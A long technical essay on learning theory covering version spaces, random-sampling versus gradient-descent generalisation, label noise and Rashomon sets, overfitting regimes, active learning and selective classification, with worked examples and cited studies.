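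3. Multiply the estimate for whichever bin the walk is now in by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to that bin's count of visits.
4. When the walk has visited all the bins about equally often, replace f by its square root, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose one bin contains a million networks and another contains one. At first, the walk is nearly always in the large bin, so the estimate for that bin grows. This makes the walk less likely to enter the large bin from the small one. The visits even out only when the large bin's estimate is a million times the small one's, which is the true ratio. The algorithm can therefore compare bins whose sizes differ by many orders of magnitude, without having to find the rare networks by luck.

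To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a ten-percentage-point range around the peak. They split this range into overlapping parts and ran a separate walk in each, with occasional swaps between neighbouring walks. The longest run still took 645 hours. Among networks with no training errors, the number of networks falls so quickly on either side of the peak that a randomly drawn one would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it. The accuracy at the peak is therefore a good estimate of what Guess and Check would achieve.

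### Does more data close the gap?

The table compares this estimate with *full-batch* gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. The figures are for the smallest network on MNIST.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

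Pakman and colleagues tested three architectures on two data sets, with both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent, for a total of twelve combinations. The gap shrank in all twelve between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four, though the increases are within the variation between training runs. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead in every case, by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

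The gap in accuracy can shrink just because both methods are getting closer to 100%, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily show that gradient descent matters less. In the table, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent at 30 images, 2.0 at 300 and 2.2 at 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grows. The ratio also rose between 30 and 600 images in four of the other five MNIST series. On Fashion-MNIST it fell in all six series, so the advantage shrank by both measures.

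Full-batch gradient descent did better than the stochastic version in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The advantage over random sampling therefore doesn't depend on the noise from using a few examples at a time.

Training set size also can't fully explain why Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Their training sets ranged from 40 to 2,500 examples, and their MNIST experiment used 250 images. Pakman and colleagues found gaps of 6.5 to 16.6 points on MNIST with 300 images. A more obvious difference is the size of the networks. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 362 weights, or about 1.4 per image, while Pakman and colleagues' smallest network had about 250 per image when trained on 300 images. If what matters is the amount of data relative to the size of the network, that would also explain why the advantage faded in Yang and colleagues' wide networks.

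The two groups also had different standards for fitting the data. Pakman and colleagues counted every network that gave the right training labels. Yang and colleagues required low training loss, which excludes many networks that get the labels right by only a small margin, and Mingard and colleagues' main experiment had a similar requirement. Some of the apparent effect of architecture in those two studies may therefore come from this stricter requirement. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang found a large volume of good networks at zero training error, and Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent did better even among networks with similar losses.

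Random sampling could therefore plausibly catch up with gradient descent with enough data, but Pakman and colleagues' experiments don't establish this. Their largest training set has 600 images, whereas the full MNIST training set has 60,000. Binary weights also need a special training method, so the gaps could be different for ordinary networks.

### Is the volume hypothesis an explanation?

Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a basic explanation, because whether a network generalises well also depends on the target. Suppose 90% of the version space by volume labels nearly all the test images correctly. If we reverse the correct label of every test image without changing the training set or the architecture, the volumes stay the same, but that 90% now mislabels nearly all the test images.

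The comparison with gradient descent is still useful. Whether a random consistent network would do as well as a trained one on a given task is a factual question. If it would, the architecture's simplicity bias is enough to explain the trained network's accuracy; otherwise, we also have to explain what training adds.

### The probability of drawing a trained network

The experiments so far measured the accuracy of random networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead started from a trained network and estimated the volume of the region around it in which networks behave almost identically to it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated the probability of drawing a network from this region, using the distribution of starting weights, to be about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

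Scherlis and Belrose's method picks a random direction in weight space and measures how far the weights can move that way before the model's predictions change by more than a small amount. With n weights, a region that extends a distance r in every direction has a volume proportional to rⁿ, so they average rⁿ over many directions. This average is hard to estimate because n is enormous. If the weights can move 1% further in one direction than in another, rⁿ is larger by a factor of more than 10^100,000, so a few rare directions can account for nearly all of the volume. To reduce this problem, they sample flatter directions more often, using information that the optimiser already stores. The estimates are still much more likely to be too low than too high.

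The Pythia figure corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. The true volume may therefore be far larger than the estimate, or training may have moved many weights to values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution.

The volume hypothesis is about relative volumes, so such a tiny probability doesn't refute it. The region around a network that generalises badly could be smaller still. To check this, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network on CIFAR10 to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, the region around this network was smaller than the one around a normally trained network, as the hypothesis predicts.

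This is only weak support, because the method measures one region at a time. *Guess and Check* would draw from all the regions together, and a million small regions can have more total volume than one large one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) defends the hypothesis on the same grounds, arguing that each good region may be small if there are enough of them.

Scherlis and Belrose themselves think the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training draws networks exactly in proportion to the prior and how well they fit, is probably false, partly because gradient descent moves much faster along steep directions than shallow ones. Suppose the loss around its lowest point is (x² + 4y²)/2, and the starting values of x and y are equally spread out. The region of low loss is twice as wide along x as along y. But gradient descent shrinks x in proportion to e^(−t) and y in proportion to e^(−4t),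 so by time t = 2 the networks are about 400 times as spread out along x as along y.

Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more realistic, in which gradient descent can favour some networks over others within a region of low loss, but its chance of ending up in a particular region is proportional to that region's volume. Testing this would require measuring the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, and comparing it with the volume of networks that have that behaviour. They suggest the first measurement as future work.

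## What happens when labels are wrong or no hypothesis is correct?

Most of the guarantees so far assume correct labels and a hypothesis class that contains the target. In real data, labels are often wrong. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite reports of label error rates between 8% and 38.5% in real-world datasets.

In the lamp problem, one wrong label on the first example left only two rules, "B and C" and "A and B and C", both wrong. If the same setting comes up again and the learner correctly records it as lit, the learner eliminates these two rules as well, and the version space is empty. More data makes this kind of failure more likely. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the true rule has a 36% chance of remaining in the version space after 20 examples and a 0.6% chance after 100.

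A richer class may always have hypotheses left, but they have to fit any wrong labels. Suppose the true rule is "yes if the temperature is at least 20 degrees", and somebody mistakenly records a "yes" at 5 degrees. No threshold fits both this label and a "no" at 7 degrees. If the class instead allows any collection of intervals, many rules fit, but each gives "yes" on a small interval around 5 degrees. If the nearest "no" examples are at 4 and 7 degrees, that interval can cover almost everything between them.

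### Letting each example rule out less

Candidate elimination removes every hypothesis that contradicts an example. In *Generalizing Version Spaces*, Hirsh (1994) instead builds a separate version space for each example, containing the hypotheses that the example allows, and intersects these sets. If each set contains exactly the hypotheses that fit its example, their intersection is the ordinary version space. The designer can also use larger sets for unreliable examples, as long as boundary sets can represent them.

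Hirsh, in *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency*, used this for data in which a small change to the description of any bad example would make it a good one. Suppose a thermometer can be off by up to one degree, and the true threshold is again 20. A reading of 19.5 is labelled "yes" because the real temperature was 20.3, and a reading of 19.8 is labelled "no". If the readings were exact, the threshold would have to be at most 19.5 and also above 19.8, which is impossible. If we allow for an error of one degree, the first example permits any threshold up to 20.5 and the second any threshold above 18.8. The thresholds that fit both examples lie between 18.8 and 20.5, a range that includes the true value.

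This doesn't help with the "yes" at 5 degrees, which would still rule out every threshold above 6. The designer also has to know how large the errors can be. *A Generalized Version Space Learning Algorithm for Noisy and Uncertain Data* (Hong and Tseng, 1997) removes that requirement. Its program counts how many positive examples each member of S covers and how many negative examples each member of G excludes, then keeps a fixed number of the best in each set. It also accepts uncertain labels, so an expert can enter an example as nine tenths negative and one tenth positive. On a standard dataset of 150 iris flowers, this method and Hirsh's both averaged 96% accuracy. The program may miss the best hypothesis, because it can discard one that would have fitted later examples better.

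### Lowering weights instead of deleting

Bayesian updating can lower a hypothesis's weight after a mistake instead of eliminating it. The learner assumes that each label is wrong with some probability η (eta), say 10%. After each example, it multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 0.9 if the hypothesis predicts the recorded label and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Each mistake divides a hypothesis's weight by nine relative to that of a hypothesis that predicted the label. If η = 0, a single mistake reduces the weight to zero, which eliminates the hypothesis.

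The table starts with equal weights and the four lamp examples, the first of which is mislabelled. Three correct examples follow: A and B on with the lamp lit, the same again, and only B on with the lamp dark.

| Rule | Mistakes in 4 examples | Weight | Mistakes in 7 examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (true) | 1 | 4.7% | 1 | 68.6% |
| B and C | 0 | 42.4% | 2 | 7.6% |
| A and B and C | 0 | 42.4% | 2 | 7.6% |
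| B | 1 | 4.7% | 2 | 7.6% |
| A | 2 | 0.5% | 2 | 7.6% |
| A and C | 1 | 4.7% | 3 | 0.8% |
| C | 2 | 0.5% | 4 | 0.1% |
| always | 4 | under 0.1% | 5 | under 0.1% |

After four examples, the learner favours the same two wrong rules that elimination would leave. But the true rule still has some weight, so the learner can still recover it.

If no hypothesis is correct, the weight in a finite class still moves towards the hypotheses with the fewest mistakes, but infinite classes are less safe. A close relative of Bayesian updating chooses the hypothesis with the shortest total description of itself and its training errors. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) reports that Grünwald and Langford showed in 2004 that this method can fail to approach the best hypothesis however much data it gets, which suggests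 that it penalises complexity too little. Zhu and Srebro calculated the worst-case error in the limit for every strength of the penalty and every noise level.

### Why a tolerance needs more examples

We can also keep every hypothesis whose training error is below some threshold. In this case, let "error" mean the probability of disagreeing with a new label, which may itself be wrong, and let b be the error of the best hypothesis in a finite class H. The following argument shows how many examples we need:

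1. A hypothesis's training error is an average of m independent results, each 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it differs from the true error by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2).
2. The chance that this happens to any hypothesis in the class is at most 2|H|e^(−mε²/2).
3. Setting this equal to δ gives m = 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/ε².
4. With that many examples, we keep every hypothesis with a training error of at most b + ε/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best hypothesis is among them and none of them has an error above b + ε.

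For the 59,049 "and" rules over ten features, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,900 examples, compared with 140 in the clean case. Halving ε raises these to about 11,700 and 280.

When the labels are right and some hypothesis is correct, one mistake is enough to eliminate a hypothesis, and a hypothesis with error ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε examples. When every hypothesis can make mistakes, we have to compare their error rates instead, and the random variation in a training error shrinks only like 1/√m, where m is the number of examples. Suppose the lamp lights when A or B is on, so that no "and" rule is correct. The rule "A" is wrong when B is on and A is off, say 24% of the time, and the rule "B" is wrong when A is on and B is off, say 26% of the time. The rules disagree on half of all examples, and "A" is right on only 52% of those. After 1,250 examples, the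 typical random variation in the difference between their training errors is still as large as the true difference.

Random label flips are less of a problem, because a rule that is nearly right rarely disagrees with the true one. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random, and the learner picks the rule with the fewest training errors. Another rule can make as few training errors as the true rule only if at least half the labels on which the two disagree are wrong. For k disagreements, the chance of that is at most 0.8^k. If the other rule has an error rate of e on correct labels, its chance of doing as well as the true rule over m examples is therefore at most (1 − 0.2e)^m. Summing this bound over the class, as before, shows that about 700 examples are enough for an error of 10% on correct labels. This is five times the number needed without noise, and it still grows as 1/ε, where ε is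 the allowed error.

Semenova and colleagues prove a bound that includes both rates. One term shrinks like 1/m and the other like √(σ²/m), where σ² is the largest variance of the mistakes among the nearly best hypotheses. If these hypotheses are never wrong, σ² is zero and only the 1/m term remains.

### The Rashomon set

We seldom know b in advance, so the usual benchmark is the lowest training error in the class. The *Rashomon set* contains every hypothesis whose training error is within a tolerance θ (theta) of that minimum. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. If some hypothesis fits all the data and θ is 0, the Rashomon set is the version space. *REALITrees* (2026) calls the Rashomon set an "ε-version space".

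More data won't necessarily reduce this set to one rule. If the lamp lights when A or B is on and all eight settings are equally likely, the rules "always", "A" and "B" each have an error of 1/4, and every other "and" rule has a higher error.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first method to list the whole set for sparse decision trees on real datasets. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an instance and gives a label at the end of each branch, called a leaf; a sparse tree has few leaves. TreeFARMS uses bounds to discard large groups of trees together. Suppose a tree's score is its training error plus 0.01 per leaf, and only trees that score 0.17 or less qualify. If two finished leaves of a half-built tree already get 16% of the training examples wrong, the full tree will score at least 0.19, because it must have at least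 three leaves. TreeFARMS can then skip every way of completing that tree.

Later methods make the list easier to compute or more complete. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) generates the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point. The algorithm in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) estimates the set, and its running time grows with the number of trees in the set rather than in the whole class. Earlier methods needed yes/no features, so a number such as a person's age had to be turned into a few fixed questions. In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) list the trees exactly while using the order of such numbers. They found that coarse yes/no versions can miss many good trees.

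Label noise tends to enlarge the Rashomon set. If each label is wrong with probability η, a hypothesis with error e on correct labels has error e(1 − 2η) + η on noisy ones, so noise multiplies the difference in error between any two hypotheses by 1 − 2η. With 20% noise and plenty of data, a tolerance of three percentage points admits hypotheses that are up to five points worse than the best one on correct labels.

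Semenova and colleagues argue that noise also has an indirect effect, because it makes complex models do worse in validation and so leads analysts to switch to a simpler class, in which a larger fraction of the hypotheses are nearly as good as the best. They observed this rise in the fraction, called the *Rashomon ratio*, on 19 datasets. A higher ratio doesn't have to mean more good hypotheses, since a simpler class is also smaller. But they also found that even if the class stays the same, the predictions of the near-best hypotheses tend to differ more from one another as noise increases.

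Many models can fit well even without noise, but *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that the set of well-fitting models can be extremely small when noise-free labels come from a complicated function. A large set is useful to people who want a model they can understand. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that such a set is likely to include a simple model, provided simple functions can approximate the complex ones well enough.

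The size of the set also depends on what we count. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) counts the combinations of yes/no decisions on N records that stay within the tolerance. That number grows like B^N, where B rises with the tolerance to a maximum of 2. If we instead count hypotheses in a fixed finite class, the number cannot exceed the size of the class.

Nobody can list all the good settings of a large neural network's weights, so researchers can study only the ones their training procedures reach. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls these the *empirical Rashomon set*.

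### Networks that fit the wrong labels too

A large enough network can fit the wrong labels exactly, so it doesn't need a tolerance. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) worked out how fitting them affects the network's error on new examples in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*. In their setup, a teacher network labels strings of yes/no inputs, and noise then reverses a fraction η of the labels. The students are deep networks whose connection weights are 0 or 1. One learner returns the smallest student that fits all the noisy labels, and the other is Guess and Check.

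If the noise is independent of the input, both learners reach an error of 2η(1 − η) on new examples with the same noise, given enough data. If the noise can depend on the input, their error is at most about 1 − 2^(−H(η)), where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η).

| Wrong labels | Teacher's error | Error with independent noise | Upper limit with any noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
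| 10% | 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 48.0% | 49.0% |

The errors lie between the noise level and the 50% error of random guessing, which is known as *tempered* overfitting. In *benign* overfitting, the error approaches the best possible, and in *catastrophic* overfitting, the learner does no better than chance. Measured against the teacher's correct labels, the student is wrong on a fraction η of new inputs, the same rate as the noise. Each new label is also wrong with probability η, and the student's answer differs from it when exactly one of the two is wrong, which gives the formula 2η(1 − η).

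To prove the upper limit, Harel and colleagues build a student in two parts. One part copies the teacher, and the other memorises which of the N training labels are wrong so that the student can reverse the teacher's answer for those inputs. There are about 2^(N × H(η)) ways to choose the wrong labels, and the second part needs only about N × H(η) weights, which is close to the minimum. The version space therefore has a volume of at least roughly 2^(−N × H(η)). For 10,000 examples with 10% wrong labels, this is about 2^(−4,700), compared with 2^(−10,000) for coin-toss labels. Harel and colleagues finish the proof with an argument from information theory, but putting this volume into the PAC-Bayes bound gives the same limit.

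A student could also fit the data by making mistakes only on the mislabelled training inputs, which would be almost harmless but requires a more complex function. With 40 yes/no inputs there are about a trillion possible instances, and specifying which 1,000 of them are exceptions takes about 31,500 bits. A pattern that only has to be right on the 10,000 training inputs, and can do anything elsewhere, takes about 4,700 bits. This helps to explain why the smallest student isn't benign. The preference for simple functions, which was an advantage with correct labels, here favours functions whose mistakes spread to new inputs.

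The theorem applies to unusual networks with at least 16 layers, each wider than about N^(3/4), where N is the number of examples. The total number of neurons must also be small compared with N, but sixteen layers of that width have fewer than N neurons only when N exceeds 65,536. The limit for arbitrary noise also gets worse if weights can take more values. With 256 values and 10% noise, it is 93%, which is useless. Still, Harel and colleagues note that in experiments with ordinary networks, the error on correct labels also rises roughly in proportion to the noise.

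In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend the approach to random networks with continuous weights, even if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. An exact copy of a small teacher has zero volume among continuous weights, so they let each copied weight vary slightly and give the unused neurons thresholds that keep them switched off. Extra neurons produce narrow spikes that fit the corrupted labels. Their error bound is roughly proportional to the fraction of corrupted labels times the width of the student. At a width of 1,000 and 1% noise, that product is 10, so the bound is informative only for narrow networks or very rare mistakes. The bound holds for a suitable range of sample sizes and eventually gets worse as the data grow.

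### When fitting wrong labels does no harm

In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) compares five learners that fit nearly all of the same 4,096 noisy labels. Each input has one informative feature with eight possible values and 16 irrelevant yes/no features. Noise reverses 20% of the labels for half of the values and 10% for the rest, so the lowest possible error is 15%. The table shows how far each learner's error exceeds this minimum.

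| Learner | Error above the minimum, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 |

Nikolaou constructed the memorise-and-smooth learner to show that exact fitting can be almost harmless. If an input was in the training data, the learner returns the stored label, even if that label is wrong. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than 1% of new ones match a stored example.

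The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar training example, so if that label is wrong, the prediction is wrong too, even for an input the learner has never seen. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) cites a 1967 result that, with plenty of data, the rule's error is at most twice the lowest achievable error. If every label has the same chance η of being wrong, the rule's error approaches 2η(1 − η) as the data grows. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so a wrong label that affects only a few of them usually doesn't change the result.

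Nikolaou proves that every learner that exactly fits the labels stores the same amount of information about the noise, about 2,400 bits in this case. These learners differ in how much their predictions on new inputs depend on the training sample. One can estimate this dependence without extra labels by training on two separate halves of the data and comparing the predictions. On 15 real datasets with added noise, choosing between large models this way lost 60% less accuracy, relative to the best choice, than using a held-out set of noisy labels. The method can fail if a model is too simple for the task, because its predictions can agree across the two halves and still be wrong.

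Benign overfitting also occurs in some linear models and neural networks. Harel and colleagues report that the proofs they reviewed all require more input dimensions than training examples. Their own theorem requires far more examples than input dimensions, so its finding of tempered overfitting doesn't contradict those proofs.

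## What can a learner do where consistent hypotheses disagree?

After the four lamp examples, "B" and "A and B" give different answers whenever B is on and A is off. Those two settings make up the *disagreement region*, the inputs on which at least two consistent hypotheses differ. Suppose again that every label is correct and the target is in the class. The target is then consistent too. If a consistent hypothesis is wrong on some input, it disagrees with the target there, so the input lies in the disagreement region. The error of any consistent hypothesis is therefore at most the probability of that region, as Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) point out in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. For the lamp, the region covers a quarter of the settings, and "B" is wrong on all of that quarter.

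A learner that meets an input in this region can predict anyway, ask somebody for the label, or decline to answer.

### Predicting with the majority

Suppose the learner has to predict each label before seeing it, and the examples can come in any order, even one that an opponent picks to cause mistakes. The *halving algorithm*, which Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, named, predicts whatever the majority of the consistent hypotheses predict. It then sees the true label and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. It makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class:

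1. If the majority is wrong, at least half of the version space is wrong, and the learner removes all of it.
2. After M mistakes, at most |H|/2^M hypotheses remain.
3. The target fits every example, so at least one hypothesis always remains. Therefore |H|/2^M ≥ 1, which means that M is at most log₂|H|.

For the 59,049 "and" rules over ten features, log₂|H| is 15.85, so the learner makes at most 15 mistakes however long the sequence is. Nilsson's *Introduction to Machine Learning* (1998) gives the bound for n features as 1.585n, and notes that the learner may see far more examples than that before it makes its last mistake. For the class of all 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings, the bound is 1,024 mistakes, one for each instance, which is the same as for a lookup table.

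The proof also works with unequal weights. Each mistake of a prior-weighted vote removes at least half of the remaining volume, and the volume can't fall below the target's prior probability P, so the vote makes at most log₂(1/P) mistakes. With the earlier prior that favoured short rules, this bound is 10 for a target with two conditions and 17 for a target with seven.

Nilsson calls the result very impractical, because the learner has to count the votes of every hypothesis in the version space. For "and" rules, a method that needs much less computation guarantees fewer mistakes. The learner predicts "no" until the first positive example, then uses the most specific consistent rule. That rule is never more general than the target, so it can be wrong only on positive examples. The first positive example leaves a rule with ten conditions, and each later mistake removes at least one, so the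 learner makes at most 11 mistakes.

### Asking for a label

In many applications, inputs are easier to collect than to label. Speech is easy to record, for example, but a person has to listen to the recording to mark where each word begins. *Active learning* lets the program choose which inputs to have labelled. Mitchell's textbook chapter recommends choosing an input that half of the hypotheses in the version space label positive, because either label eliminates half of them.

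On the forty-switch panel, the learner can turn on every switch except switch 1. The lamp then lights only if switch 1 is a dummy, which is true of half the rules. Testing each switch this way identifies the right rule among a trillion with 40 questions. Random settings are much less informative. If twenty switches are live, a random setting lights the lamp about once in a million tries.

Choosing which examples to label also greatly reduces the number of labels needed to learn a threshold on a line. Earlier, 37 random labelled temperatures were enough for a 95% chance that every consistent threshold has an error of at most 10%. Suppose the learner instead draws 37 temperatures without labels and sorts them. The threshold lies in one of 38 gaps, and the learner can find the right one by asking for the label of the middle temperature, then of the middle one in whichever half remains, and so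 on. This takes at most six labels and leaves the same version space as labelling all 37. For an error of 0.1%, the learner needs 12 labels instead of about 3,700. In general, it needs about log₂(1/ε) labels instead of about 1/ε, where ε is the error it will accept.

Halving the version space with each question doesn't always reduce error much, though. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) gives an example with two separate thresholds, each between 0 and 1, where half of the inputs test one threshold and half test the other. The version space is a rectangle whose sides, a and b, are the ranges still possible for the two thresholds. Its volume is ab, but the average error of the Gibbs learner is (a + b)/6. Ten questions about the first threshold shrink the volume by a factor of 1,024 but leave an error of 16.7%, because the second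 threshold could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Five questions about each threshold shrink the volume by the same factor and leave an error of 1%.

*Query by committee* avoids this problem. The learner draws two hypotheses at random from the version space, runs both on a stream of unlabelled inputs, and asks for a label only when they disagree. In the two-threshold problem, the hypotheses disagree more often about the threshold with the wider range, so most questions are about that threshold. If the target is also a random draw from the prior, the rate at which the two hypotheses disagree equals the Gibbs learner's error. The learner can therefore stop after a long enough run of agreement, which in Freund and colleagues' version is 206 inputs when 20 questions have been asked and ε and δ are both 5%. They proved that the error falls exponentially with the number of questions if each question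 yields at least some fixed amount of information on average, and that this condition holds for certain linear classifiers.

In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed asking for the labels of inputs on which a committee of consistent hypotheses disagrees, because nobody can calculate the volumes needed to split the version space exactly in half for most realistic hypothesis classes. These inputs become harder to find as the error falls. At an error of 1%, the committee has to look at about 100 inputs to find one it disagrees about.

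### How quickly the region shrinks

Cohn and colleagues proposed an even simpler strategy, in which the learner takes inputs as they come and asks for the label of each one in the disagreement region. The learner doesn't need to store the version space. As with the forty-switch panel, it only has to check whether some hypothesis fits the existing data and labels the new input "yes", and whether another fits the data and labels it "no". It asks for the label if both hypotheses exist.

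This strategy does not search for good questions, yet it can still reduce the number of labels needed exponentially. The reduction depends on the *disagreement coefficient*, θ, which *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) credits to Hanneke's work in 2007. For each r, the hypotheses that differ from the target on at most a fraction r of inputs have a disagreement region, the set of inputs on which at least two of them differ. θ is the largest possible ratio of that region's probability to r. For thresholds, these hypotheses extend a distance r (measured in probability) to either side of the target, so the region has probability 2r and θ is 2.

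Suppose every consistent hypothesis now has an error of at most r. The disagreement region then has a probability of at most θr, and no consistent hypothesis is wrong outside it. By the VC bound, about θd labels from inside the region, where d is the VC dimension, reduce the error rate there to at most 1/(2θ) for every hypothesis still consistent. The overall error is then at most θr × 1/(2θ) = r/2. Since each batch of about θd labels halves the error bound, the learner needs about θd log₂(1/ε) labels to reach an error of ε, ignoring some smaller factors, whereas random labelling needs about d/ε.

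The saving disappears if θ is very large. Suppose a device works only within some range of temperatures, and the class contains every such interval. If the range covers 20% of the temperatures that occur, it takes about five random questions to find a temperature at which the device works, and then two binary searches of about ten questions each to locate the ends to within roughly 0.1%. But if the range might cover only 0.1% of temperatures, we can divide the scale into 1,000 such ranges, and each "no" rules out only one of them. Dasgupta proved in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that no way of choosing the questions avoids this, so active learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels here, as random labelling does.

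The coefficient θ reflects this difference. If the true interval has probability w, a tiny interval anywhere else on the scale differs from it by only slightly more than w. For every input, then, some interval within that distance disagrees with the true one, so θ is at least 1/w, which is 5 for the wide range and 1,000 for the narrow one. Most of the work is in finding one positive example. If someone can name a single temperature at which the device works, only the two binary searches remain.

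Wrong labels also limit the saving. If the best hypothesis in the class has an error of ν, active learning needs about ν times as many labels as random labelling in the worst case, according to Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning*. If ν is 10%, the saving is about tenfold, however small ε is. In one of Dasgupta's simulations, with linear classifiers and a best possible error of 5%, choosing which points to label gave no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. After that it helped a lot, and 50 chosen labels did as well as about 500 random ones. However, the simulated learner had an unrealistic advantage, because it knew how many training errors the best classifier made.

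Choosing which inputs to label has helped much less in recent tests on real tasks. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that it improved results by only 1–4% over random choice when labels were scarce. Creating altered copies of the labelled examples, or also training on unlabelled ones, improved results by up to 60%. Choosing which inputs to label still gave some further improvement when combined with these methods. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports no significant difference in final accuracy between active and passive querying in any of 15 categories. For metal nuts, active querying reached its final accuracy in four rounds instead of nine, but reviewers had corrected the same errors by the end under both methods.

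### Declining to answer

Mitchell's unanimity rule answers only outside the disagreement region, where its answers are always right under the assumptions of the clean case. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no rule that guarantees zero error can answer more often. Where two consistent hypotheses differ, either could be the target, so any answer would be wrong for one of them.

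The fraction of inputs that the learner answers is its *coverage*. For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage after m examples is at least

1 − (0.69K + ln(1/δ))/m

where K is the number of hypotheses or the number of possible instances, whichever is smaller. For "and" rules over ten features, K is 1,024, and guaranteeing 90% coverage takes about 7,100 examples. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% took 140. The larger figure is the one we got earlier for the class of all labellings, because this proof allows the set of inputs on which the hypotheses agree to be any set at all.

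Particular cases can turn out far better than the guarantee. When the target was "feature 1 is present" and all instances were equally likely, 21 examples usually left only the target, so the learner could classify every new instance. But the guarantee can't be much improved for all classes. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 kinds of part in equal numbers, exactly one kind is defective, and the learner has seen 500 kinds, all good. Each of the 500 remaining hypotheses is wrong on at most two kinds, an error of at most 0.2%. But they disagree about every unseen kind, because one hypothesis labels it defective and the rest label it good, so the unanimity rule declines to answer half the time. The halving algorithm classifies every new kind as good and makes one mistake, when the defective part turns up.

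A learner can have a version space full of accurate hypotheses and still abstain constantly. How often it abstains depends on how much the hypotheses' mistakes overlap, which the disagreement coefficient θ measures. If every consistent hypothesis has an error of at most r, the learner abstains on at most a fraction θr of inputs. It abstains on the same inputs whose labels Cohn and colleagues' strategy would request. *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) used this link to turn results about abstaining into results about requesting labels.

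For linear classifiers in the plane, coverage can stay at zero however many examples the learner sees. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with positive examples on one arc and negative examples on the other. A new point between two seen points on an arc sticks out beyond the straight line that joins them. Some straight boundary can therefore separate the new point from its neighbours and still fit all the data, so the consistent classifiers disagree about the point and the learner abstains. The VC bound still applies, so the error of every consistent classifier goes to zero as the learner sees more examples, even though it abstains on every new point.

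That distribution is contrived. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that if the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the coverage approaches 100% as the data grow. A small subset of the examples then determines the whole version space, just as the two temperatures on either side of the gap determine it for a threshold, whereas on the arcs new examples keep changing it.

### Ensembles of neural networks

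The exact disagreement region is useless for a large network. Zhang and colleagues showed that a large enough network can fit any labels, so it can fit the whole training set together with either label for any new image. Every new image is therefore in the region, and a learner that follows the unanimity rule never answers. The region might be informative for a smaller network, but nobody can compute it reliably, because training can fail to fit a label even when some setting of the weights would fit it.

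A single network's confidence is a poor substitute for disagreement between hypotheses. Cohn and colleagues trained a network on a target made of two separate regions, one of which the first random sample had missed. They then repeatedly requested labels for points where the network's output was neither clearly yes nor clearly no. After ten rounds the network still hadn't learned the missed region, because its output there was a clear no. They did better with two networks that stood in for Mitchell's S and G. Both were trained to fit the data, but one to classify as few other points as possible as yes, and the other as many as possible.

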